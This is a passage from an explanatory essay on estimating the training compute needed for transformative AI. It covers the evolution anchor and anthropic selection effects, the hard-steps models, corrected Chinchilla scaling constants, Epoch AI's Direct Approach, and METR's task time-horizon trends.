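Shulman's slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* treat evolution's difficulty in producing a feature as an upper bound on ours, because people can plan and use theory while natural selection only explores nearby variations. Engineers achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission within decades, though evolution never produced either.

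Evolution was an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and because a bigger brain uses more energy and delays maturity, greater intelligence was no advantage in many environments. Where life was short, there was little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection went into the arms race between immune systems and parasites, and harmful mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Cotra adds that the number of animals depended on how many a habitat could feed, probably far more than an efficient search needs, and that one animal's survival is a very noisy measure of how good its brain is. An engineer could use smaller populations, test for intelligence directly, and end each test long before a natural lifetime was over.

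Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that there was no good basis for choosing. These savings would reduce 1e41 FLOP to 1e36, 1e31 or 1e16. The last figure is absurdly low, since a V100 chip performs 1e16 FLOP in under two minutes. Grok 4's training run gives a more useful limit. It used about 5e26 FLOP and didn't produce a transformative system, which suggests that the methods of 2025 save no more than about 14 orders of magnitude on 1e41.

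No one can do better than that because the compute a clever search saves depends on where the good designs for intelligence lie among all the possible designs. A well-aimed search can skip most of the work if small improvements lead steadily to bigger ones, but it may save very little if good designs are isolated. To measure this, researchers would have to evolve intelligence in several different ways and compare the compute each one took, and they haven't yet evolved it once.

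The 1e41 figure also leaves out some computation. Engineers would have to simulate an environment, whereas evolution tested animals in the physical world. Shulman and Bostrom expected a simple, specially designed environment to work better than a copy of nature, but a detailed enough physical simulation would take an infeasible amount of compute. Cotra pointed out that for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more compute than simulating their nervous systems.

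She left the median of her evolution estimate at 1e41. She had spent less time on it than on the others, and she had also left out factors that would have raised the estimate, which gave her a convenient excuse to ignore the savings. Lowering the median by more than three orders of magnitude would also have put it below her long-horizon neural network estimate of 1e38, although simulated evolution is supposed to be the less efficient method. Her distribution does allow for savings, since it has a spread of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards low values.

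### The planets nobody observes

All of this assumes that a second run of evolution would produce intelligent life again. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, brains improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems up to ours, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligent life. In both cases, people who evolved would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet.

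This makes intelligence different from most other products of evolution. Shulman contrasts it with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to find ourselves on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is good evidence that it isn't that hard. But we could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence, however hard it was to evolve.

The cost of being wrong about this is easy to calculate. If one planet in 10^k succeeds, an engineer needs about 10^k attempts on average, so rerunning evolution until it works takes about

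10^k × 10^41 = 10^(41+k) FLOP

With k = 1 this is 1e42, a trivial change given the other uncertainties. With k = 10 it is 1e51. With k = 1,000 we can learn nothing from the estimate about what engineers could ever do.

However, k should only include failures that an engineer would have to repeat. If life almost never starts, intelligent life is rare, but that doesn't raise the compute requirement, because an engineer with a working computer doesn't need to start life and planets without life have no neurons to simulate. The requirement depends instead on how often evolution gets from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence.

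### Two ways to reason from being here

How much, if at all, should our own existence change our view of k? Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading answers with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, which is the set of observers you count as relevantly like yourself. You would exist either way, so heads and tails stay equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms under heads but only 1% of people would be under tails.

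Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random member of all possible observers. A world with a hundred times as many people in your situation becomes a hundred times as probable, so you start out favouring tails 100 to 1. Learning your room number then brings you to even odds.

Now suppose that you start out at even odds between one living planet in 10 evolving intelligence and one in 10^1000. SSA gives:

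(1/2) / (1/2) × 1/1 = 1

All members of the reference class "evolved intelligent beings" live on planets where evolution succeeded, whichever possibility is true, so the odds don't move. (The universe has to be big enough to contain some intelligent life even in the hard case. In a small universe, the hard case would probably leave nobody to ask the question, and that counts against it.) SIA gives:

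(1/2) / (1/2) × 10^-1 / 10^-1000 = 10^999

This is overwhelming support for easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom remark that somebody who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case is false, even if all the other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one.

Most people feel there must be something wrong with SIA if we can use it to learn so much about biology without studying any. SIA also makes you certain that there are infinitely many observers like you, if you give that any probability at all. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) adds that SIA would favour almost any bizarre theory with enough copies of us in it, such as one that gives each planet a vast number of duplicates on "other planes".

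But SSA has its own problems. Its answers depend on the reference class, and there's no agreed way to choose one. In the coin toss, if your reference class contains only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, learning your room number no longer favours heads. SSA also leads to the doomsday argument, which infers that humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be unusually early among all the people who ever live. Philosophers have repeatedly proposed SIA to avoid that conclusion.

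Even under SIA, the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible is not the best supported, because we live on an old planet and see no aliens. If intelligence arose quickly and everywhere, fewer civilisations would be in this position. We might see no aliens because civilisations rarely spread. SIA favours this kind of explanation over rare intelligence, since it leaves more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument by Katja Grace that this should make very powerful AI seem less likely, since such an AI could presumably spread between the stars.

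If advanced civilisations can run conscious simulations of people in our position, most observers like us might be simulated. Their number would then depend on how much of the universe's computing resources civilisations claim. Once intelligence is common enough for civilisations to claim nearly all of those resources, making it more common adds hardly any observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. If one civilisation can settle a whole galaxy, which has roughly 1e11 stars, k could be around 10 with little penalty under SIA. SIA therefore rules out hopelessly large values of k, but it doesn't fully justify returning to the original estimate of 1e41.

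### Abilities that evolved more than once

Under SSA, we have to rely on the biological evidence, much of which is affected by the same selection effect. That effect guarantees that everything intelligence requires evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved twice or in another branch of the tree of life. So when an ability evolves independently in several lineages (convergent evolution), that is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

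Octopuses are the best example. Their last common ancestor with us lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have large central nervous systems and good memories, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and ravens, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach food. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, also seem comparable to apes in intelligence. These cases make it hard to believe that evolving a crow's brain from a worm's nervous system requires a one-in-a-billion accident.

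Luck in their common ancestor could still have helped all these animals evolve intelligence. That ancestor already had a nervous system, of a kind that evolved only once as far as anyone knows, and it may have had some less obvious advantage too. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use opsins, a family of proteins the common ancestor already had. Shulman suggests that the ancestral brain design might likewise have been unusually easy to extend, in which case octopuses and people both benefit from the same luck. Animals could also share more recent luck. If mammals and birds only became clever because an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, then elephants and crows are weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily than they seem.

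The evidence from convergent evolution mainly covers the stretch from simple nervous systems to clever animals, because no other species on Earth has developed technology such as radio. Crow intelligence may be a dead end, like a chess program that beats every human at chess but can't be turned into anything else. But the first species to reach our level may also prevent others from doing so. We have taken over the niche, and no other human species survives. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) stresses this possibility, and cites comparative research that found precursors in other animals for every higher human ability. The fact that only we have reached this level is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about how hard it is for clever animals to evolve human-level intelligence.

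### What the timing rules out

The dates of evolution's main events are another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to evolve on Earth as the planet stays habitable, to within a small factor. He saw no reason for these times to be related, since the first depends on biology and the second on the Sun. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared earlier in our planet's life. If it typically takes far longer, most planets become uninhabitable before it evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to do so late. Carter therefore thought that intelligence was probably very unlikely to evolve on any given planet.

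Carter explained this with hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. His later *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

Lock-picking shows how such steps behave. Imagine that many burglars each have one hour to pick two locks, in order, by trial and error. The first lock takes ten hours on average and the second a thousand, so nearly all of the burglars fail. Among the few who succeed, the first lock opens after about 20 minutes on average, the second about 20 minutes later, and about 20 minutes are left over. Within a single hour, each lock is about equally likely to open in any given minute, so a harder lock makes success rarer without changing when the successes happen.

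On average, n hard steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 equal parts, so we can estimate the number of steps from the time left over. Carter first assumed that Earth would remain habitable for as long as the Sun burns normally, about 10 billion years in total, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models shortened the estimate to between 5 and 6 billion years, with about one billion left. That gives about four or five steps, and Carter proposed five or six in his 2007 paper.

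The calculation also shows that evolution can't have needed hundreds of hard steps in sequence. If there are n hard steps, the chance that the last one falls within the first 80% of the habitable period is 0.8^n. This is 21% for seven steps, a figure Shulman and Bostrom report from a similar calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. It falls to about 1% for twenty steps and to 2 in 10 billion for a hundred.

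We can also estimate when the hard steps happened. Suppose there were four, and the last was the appearance of human intelligence. The other three could have happened at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years or so. The chance that at least one of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 3 × 6/4,500, or 0.4%, so there was probably at most one hard step in that time. But for the 560 million years since our common ancestor with octopuses, the chance is about one in three, so timing alone can't rule out a second hard step since nervous systems evolved.

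Timing also can't show how hard a hard step was. If four steps have an average wait of 100 habitable periods each, about 4 planets in 10 billion will complete them all in time. If the average wait is a million habitable periods each, about 4 in 1e26 will. The planets that succeed have the same history in both cases, but k rises from about 9 to about 25.

Shulman and Bostrom mention a further loophole in a footnote. Suppose a nervous system capable of growing into ours appears on average once in 100 billion years, while an inferior kind appears once in 10 million years and, once established, prevents the better kind from evolving. The better kind will come first on only one planet in 10,000. When it does, it will appear within about 10 million years, because otherwise the inferior kind would have come first. An extremely lucky event would then look quick and easy. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall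 suggest in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022) that something similar could have happened with the genetic code, where simpler chemical alternatives might have limited the complexity of later life. They call the idea speculative, but it affects the step an AI engineer should worry about most, the original design of the brain.

### Were there any hard steps?

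Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation with up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They assumed no prior knowledge of each transition's expected waiting time, so they spread their probability evenly over its logarithm, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 1e10 billion years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for observers only seeing histories in which every transition happened in time.

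Before the update, there was an 18% probability that waiting times were short enough to give evolution more than a 1% chance of completing all four transitions within Earth's habitable period. After the update, the probability was 0.03%. The fossil record shows that the transitions took hundreds of millions of years, which is strong evidence against short waiting times. It can't be evidence against long ones, so nearly all the remaining probability is on long waiting times.

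This result depends heavily on the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, with three transitions, the prior would have to exclude waiting times longer than about 40 billion years to put even 10% of the probability on a better than one-in-ten chance of intelligence. They consider that limit unreasonably strict, because a transition that needs a particular combination of many rare changes could take almost any length of time. They also note that SIA would reverse their result, and that finding a second independent origin for any of the transitions would rule out extreme rarity for that one. Multicellular life, for example, evolved more than 40 times.

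Mills and colleagues, who include Earth scientists and astronomers, think there may have been no hard steps. A transition that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no recognisable fossils. They illustrate this with *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria roughly 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three photosynthetic species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would not know they had existed. Alternatively, the first lineage to make a transition may have occupied the niche and stopped others from following.

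Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to oxygen. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and Earth's air has only reliably contained that much for about 400 million years, the last 9% of its history. So we couldn't have evolved much earlier, however easy the biology was. Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

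Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which land vertebrates and then intelligence had to wait for oxygen. This weakened the case for rarity, but the model still put more than 60% probability on the chance of intelligence being less than one in a trillion. The wait for oxygen also explains only part of Carter's coincidence, because it leaves open why oxygen took billions of years to build up rather than millions or trillions.

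Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a middle position. He keeps the hard steps but adds delays after them while the planet changes. With a total delay of Δ and a habitable period of t, the last of n steps should come on average at

(n × t + Δ) / (n + 1)

With a delay of 1.5 billion years and a habitable period of 5.7 billion, this fits our arrival date with two or three hard steps instead of four. His candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates us from other animals. He includes the last because he sees no reason a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. If that's right, only one of his hard steps, the one between clever animals and us, matters for building AI.

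Engineers may already have avoided part of this problem. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that language might have needed an extremely unlikely combination of genes. GPT-3 learned to write fluent English with about 1e23 FLOP because it could learn from text that people had already written, so engineers don't have to repeat the evolution of language, however unlikely it was.

### What the correction does to the distribution

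Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects don't destroy the argument from evolution. SIA strongly supports it, and SSA gives it perhaps moderate support, mostly because of convergent evolution. That seems fair for k between simple nervous systems and crows. For the last step, and for the design of the first brains, SSA implies that luck could have played a large part without our being able to detect it.

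The effect is mostly on the upper tail. Suppose, for illustration, that someone models the evolution estimate as a bell curve centred on 1e41 FLOP, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. They then add a 25% chance of hidden luck that engineers would have to reproduce, with k anywhere from 0 to 20. The median rises only to about 3e42 FLOP, but the chance that 1e46 FLOP isn't enough rises from 16% to 30%. Someone who accepts SIA would put less weight on large k, and someone who expects one very hard step would put more.

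The formula 10^(41+k) may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the engineer starts again after every failure. A real planet has to, since its sun eventually makes it uninhabitable, but a simulation has no such deadline. Say that two steps after the first neurons each take, on average, 100 times as long as the whole history of nervous systems. Starting over each time would need about 20,000 attempts, or 2e45 FLOP. Letting one simulation run until both steps are complete would take about 200 times as long as evolution did, or 2e43 FLOP. (This doesn't help if the simulation has settled into a dead end.)

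Some of the brain-based estimates have the same weakness. Selection effects can make the brain's design seem easier to find than it was, but they don't change how much computation a brain performs, so they don't affect Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s. The short-horizon neural network estimate is also largely unaffected, because it uses the brain mainly as a guide to model size. The long-horizon estimate is more vulnerable, because it relies on evolution as evidence that a search over long lifetimes will find a good general learner.

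The lifetime anchor is even more exposed to this selection effect, because it leaves out the search that gave children brains ready to learn. If a good starting design is extremely rare and engineers can't copy it from nature, the three orders of magnitude that Cotra added could be far too few. The genome anchor is also affected, because the genome's small size shows that a compact recipe for a human brain exists, but not how many other recipes evolution would have had to try, on how many planets, before finding one that worked.

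## How to extrapolate from the scaling of trained models

Unlike brains and evolution, language models provide evidence about systems people already know how to build, so one can fit a curve to their errors and extend it. But the curve predicts how well a model guesses the next word, and estimating the compute needed for transformative AI requires knowing what work a system can do. One way to connect the two is to estimate how long a model could pass for a human expert. Another is to measure the length of the longest tasks models can finish and how fast it is growing.

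### The scaling law and its constants

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 2 nats typically gives that token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

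L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from training it on too little text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to repeat the fit but didn't have the data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph by reading off each point's position and colour. Their fit gave different constants:

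| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| The same fit before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

Some of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the fitting procedure. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual method, which starts a search from every point on a grid of possible constants (4,500 starting points for this formula) and keeps the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues have since confirmed that they averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search stopped too early.

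The corrected constants pass a simple check. The original ones imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20, in line with the same team's two other methods. The corrected ones imply about 20. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

If the formula holds, unlimited compute could lower Chinchilla's loss by only 0.157 nats, or 8%. Everything that a far larger model of this kind can do and Chinchilla can't has to come from that 8%, so we need to interpret the loss before we can use it to draw conclusions about transformative AI.

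### How long a model can pass for an expert

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed an interpretation of a model's loss, L, that they and their colleagues at Epoch AI call the Direct Approach. In it, a judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a human expert or the model wrote it. An ideal judge knows exactly how probable each token is under either possibility and updates by Bayes' rule. On average, each token gives this judge evidence equal to the model's excess loss, L − E, where E is the true unpredictability of human text.

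Suppose the judge starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1). That takes about ln(9), or 2.2 nats, of evidence. Chinchilla's text supplies 0.157 nats per token, so an ideal judge needs about 14 tokens, roughly a sentence.

People are much worse at this. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert needs s times as many tokens as the ideal judge, and they call s the slowdown factor. The length of passage an expert needs, which they call k-performance, is then roughly

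k = 2.2 × s / (L − E)

Nobody had measured s, so the researchers polled their colleagues, whose median answer was about 53. At that value, an expert would need about 740 tokens, or a page, to recognise text written by Chinchilla.

The next step is to choose the k required for a transformative model. Barnett and Besiroglu chose writing scientific papers as the task, reasoning that AI able to do science would probably be transformative. Epoch AI puts the average paper at about 5,600 tokens. Its default 80% interval for k, also from an internal poll, is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers.

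For an expert to need 21,000 tokens, the excess loss has to be 2.2 × 53 / 21,000, or about 0.0055 nats. That is 1/28 of Chinchilla's.

### Reading off the compute

Lowering the excess loss tenfold means lowering both the size term and the data term tenfold. With the printed exponents, the model has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.34), about 870, and the data by 10^(1/0.28), about 3,700. Compute grows by the product of these factors, about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The excess loss of a well-proportioned model is therefore roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15.

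A passage ten times longer therefore costs 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute. With the corrected exponents it costs 5.6.

Chinchilla's training took about 6e23 FLOP. With the corrected constants, a 28-fold reduction in excess loss takes 1.45 × 5.6, or about 8.1 more orders of magnitude, which brings the requirement to about 1e32 FLOP. The printed constants, which Barnett and Besiroglu used, give about 3e34. (Epoch AI's description of its interactive model gives A as 306, apparently a misprint for 406. Using 306 would lower the result by a factor of about two, which hardly matters here.)

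*Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' guide to the method, made the same comparison by running Epoch AI's code with each set of constants. The median requirement fell from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP, a correction about as large as in the earlier comparison. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the code uses somewhat different inputs and treats several of them as uncertain.

The distribution around these medians is very wide. The standard deviation in the polls is about 0.8 orders of magnitude for k and 0.7 for s. Combined, these give a standard deviation of about 1.1 orders of magnitude in passage length, or 7 in compute using the printed exponents. About two thirds of the probability then lies between 3e27 and 2e41 FLOP. Roughly 9% lies below 1e25 FLOP, an amount developers had already used by 2023, so Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted the distribution to account for the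 fact that no transformative AI had appeared.

The width comes from the two guessed numbers. Convergence Analysis changed them in the interactive model. Making the required passages ten times longer moved the median forecast date from 2033 to 2057, and assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076. The second change raises the compute requirement by seven or eight orders of magnitude.

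Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and accuracy. The experiment would be cheap compared with almost anything else that could narrow the estimate as much. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent validation as a main weakness of compute-based forecasts, and this forecast is one of the few with an obvious test.

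### Is it really an upper bound?

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound, because they assume that a model which can't be told apart from an expert must be as competent as the expert, but a model can be that competent without resembling one. A Go program, for example, can play better than any person in a style that no person would use. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the blog post introducing the approach, therefore uses imitation to bound the difficulty of training a model that thinks reliably over long passages. It doesn't claim that developers will get there by copying people exactly, and they may well find a method that needs less compute.

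Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as language models of the present type remain dominant. To turn the bound into a central estimate, its interactive model multiplies the distance from 1e25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 1e32 becomes 1e30, and 3e34 becomes about 5e31. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, its author also adjusted downward and reached a similar estimate, a personal distribution centred on 1e32 FLOP for 2023 algorithms with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

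This bound is soft, however. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, identifies two assumptions it mostly depends on: that indistinguishable output is enough for human-level performance, and that models keep improving as the scaling laws predict.

The first assumption is in some tension with the slowdown factor. A scientific paper reports experiments that somebody ran, and a model might learn to write papers that look right without being able to discover anything. Barnett and Besiroglu can reply that their judge may have tools and unlimited time, and so could check whether the results are true. But a judge that thorough would miss much less of the evidence, so the slowdown factor would be well below 53. With an ideal judge, the requirement rises from 1e32 to about 4e41 FLOP. The 1e32 figure therefore depends on a judge who overlooks a great deal,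 and anyone who relies on it has to argue that what the judge overlooks doesn't matter for doing science. Perhaps it doesn't matter, since most of the statistical traces that distinguish a model's writing are presumably trivial.

The second assumption involves a very long extrapolation. At 1e32 FLOP, the corrected law implies a model with about 1e15 parameters trained on 1e16 tokens, ten thousand times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. *Skaling* (2026) tests how well several scaling formulas predict runs outside the range used to fit them. In one test, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the range as inside it. A newer formula nearly halved the error inside the range but hardly reduced it far outside, though it did much better in another test. These tests cover a small part of the extrapolation that the Direct Approach needs.

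E is a particular problem because the fit shows the loss that this kind of model approaches when trained in this way on this text, which needn't equal the true unpredictability of human writing. If some limitation that scale doesn't remove kept that loss 0.01 nats above the true value, an expert with a slowdown factor of 53 could recognise any such model within about 12,000 tokens, and no amount of compute would reach the target of 21,000. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated E with a standard error of 0.03, so the data can't exclude such a gap. If there is one, the Direct Approach gives no upper bound, although transformative AI might still be quite feasible by other means.

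### Loss and usefulness

Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't tell us how ability on particular tasks depends on it. In *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, Robertson discusses a paper that found predictable improvement with falling loss on only 39% of tasks. He objects that the graphs were classified informally and that other reasonable people might have classified them differently. That is a fair criticism of the percentage, but it doesn't give us reason to be confident in predicting a specific ability, such as choosing a good experiment, from the loss.

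Developers also no longer train models only in the way the law describes. They now follow text prediction with a lot of reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check, and let the model reason at length before answering. Because this further training doesn't aim at writing like a person, the model may prove a difficult theorem in a style that any reader would recognise as a machine's. It would then be very useful despite its poor k-performance. This makes the Direct Approach more plausible as an upper bound for mathematics and programming, but less useful as an estimate. Reinforcement learning helps less with research tasks whose success is slow or hard to check, because developers have fewer rewards to train on.

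### Measuring the length of tasks

Another approach is to measure the work models can do instead of their loss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one such measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and research, then had models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the probability of success as a function of how long the task takes a person. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model takes to do them.

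| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

(The Claude models are Anthropic's. The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and METR later lowered the recent ones by up to 20%.)

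The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's original paper found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 onwards, while *Time Horizon 1.1* found 89 days for models released since 2024. Several later estimates were around four months. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, 8 if every four months and 17 if every 89 days.

Measurements of the longest time horizons are poor. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using, because only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR had often guessed how long the longest tasks take people instead of measuring it. She gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, which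 is more than a year's growth at a four-month doubling time.

METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on another outlet's reporting, states that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

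### Turning a horizon into compute

METR plots horizons against release dates, so a forecaster who wants compute has to bring in a second trend. If horizons and effective compute both grow exponentially, the ratio of their growth rates tells you how much compute goes with a given increase in horizon:

extra orders of magnitude = log₁₀(target horizon / current horizon) × log₁₀(annual growth of compute) / log₁₀(annual growth of horizon)

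For example, a target horizon of 2,000 hours, or a working year, is 125 times longer than a current horizon of 16 hours, a difference of 2.1 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and horizons grow eightfold a year, reaching the target requires 2.1 × 1.03 / 0.90, or about 2.4, orders of magnitude more effective compute. At these rates, that would take a little over two years.

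| Doubling time of the horizon | Extra orders of magnitude from 16 hours | From 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 months | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The table uses a fixed growth rate for effective compute. This isn't quite right, because the seven-month trend includes earlier years, when compute may have grown at a different rate. Both growth rates should come from the same period.

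All of these figures are relative to today's models. To get an absolute requirement, one has to combine them with the training compute of a model whose horizon is known, but developers have stopped publishing compute figures. If the frontier in 2026 is at about 3e27 FLOP, as Epoch AI's trend suggests, 2.4 more orders of magnitude would give about 7e29 FLOP. This requirement assumes 2026 algorithms, so it isn't directly comparable with Cotra's medians for 2020.

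The method also assumes that the ratio between the two trends will stay the same, but there is no strong reason why it should. Any two exponential trends over the same years have a steady ratio, whether or not one causes the other. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR study inside Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but this estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

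If research speeds up in this way, better algorithms should also make effective compute grow faster. A forecaster who uses a fast recent trend for horizons and an older, slower one for effective compute will underestimate the distance. If effective compute is really growing thirtyfold a year while horizons grow eightfold, the distance from 16 hours to a working year is 3.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of 2.4.

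### Tests and real work

Errors in measuring how long people take to do METR's tasks don't matter much. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that noise in the human times may inflate the best models' horizons enough to justify reducing them by about 30%, and possibly by anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction adds less than 0.2 orders of magnitude to the estimated compute. A bigger worry is whether the tasks resemble the work that would transform an economy.

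The kind of task matters far more. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. At the four-month doubling time, the computer-use gap adds about two orders of magnitude to the distance.

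Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%.

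One can fit a curve like METR's to these figures, but only crudely, because there are only two points for each month. The fit gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so the horizon doubles about every five months. On real work, then, the horizon is perhaps a twentieth of that on the newest benchmark, and it is growing only somewhat more slowly. (Naam finds much slower growth in the 80% horizon.) At the five-month rate, going from two hours to a working year takes about 4.2 orders of magnitude more compute. With the same guess of 3e27 FLOP for the frontier, that comes to 5e31 FLOP. The benchmark trend, with a start at 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives 2e29 FLOP.

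OpenAI's figures are about real research, but they aren't necessarily the better guide. Staff at an AI company probably give agents tasks they expect them to manage, and the mix of tasks can change from month to month. Still, the difference of more than two orders of magnitude is a reasonable indication of how much the choice of tasks matters.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single trend in hours can't represent this weakness. If reinforcement learning on checkable problems has driven most of the recent growth in time horizons, the horizon for choosing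 a research direction may depend on compute quite differently, and nobody has a long enough series of measurements to say how.

### Which horizon would be transformative?

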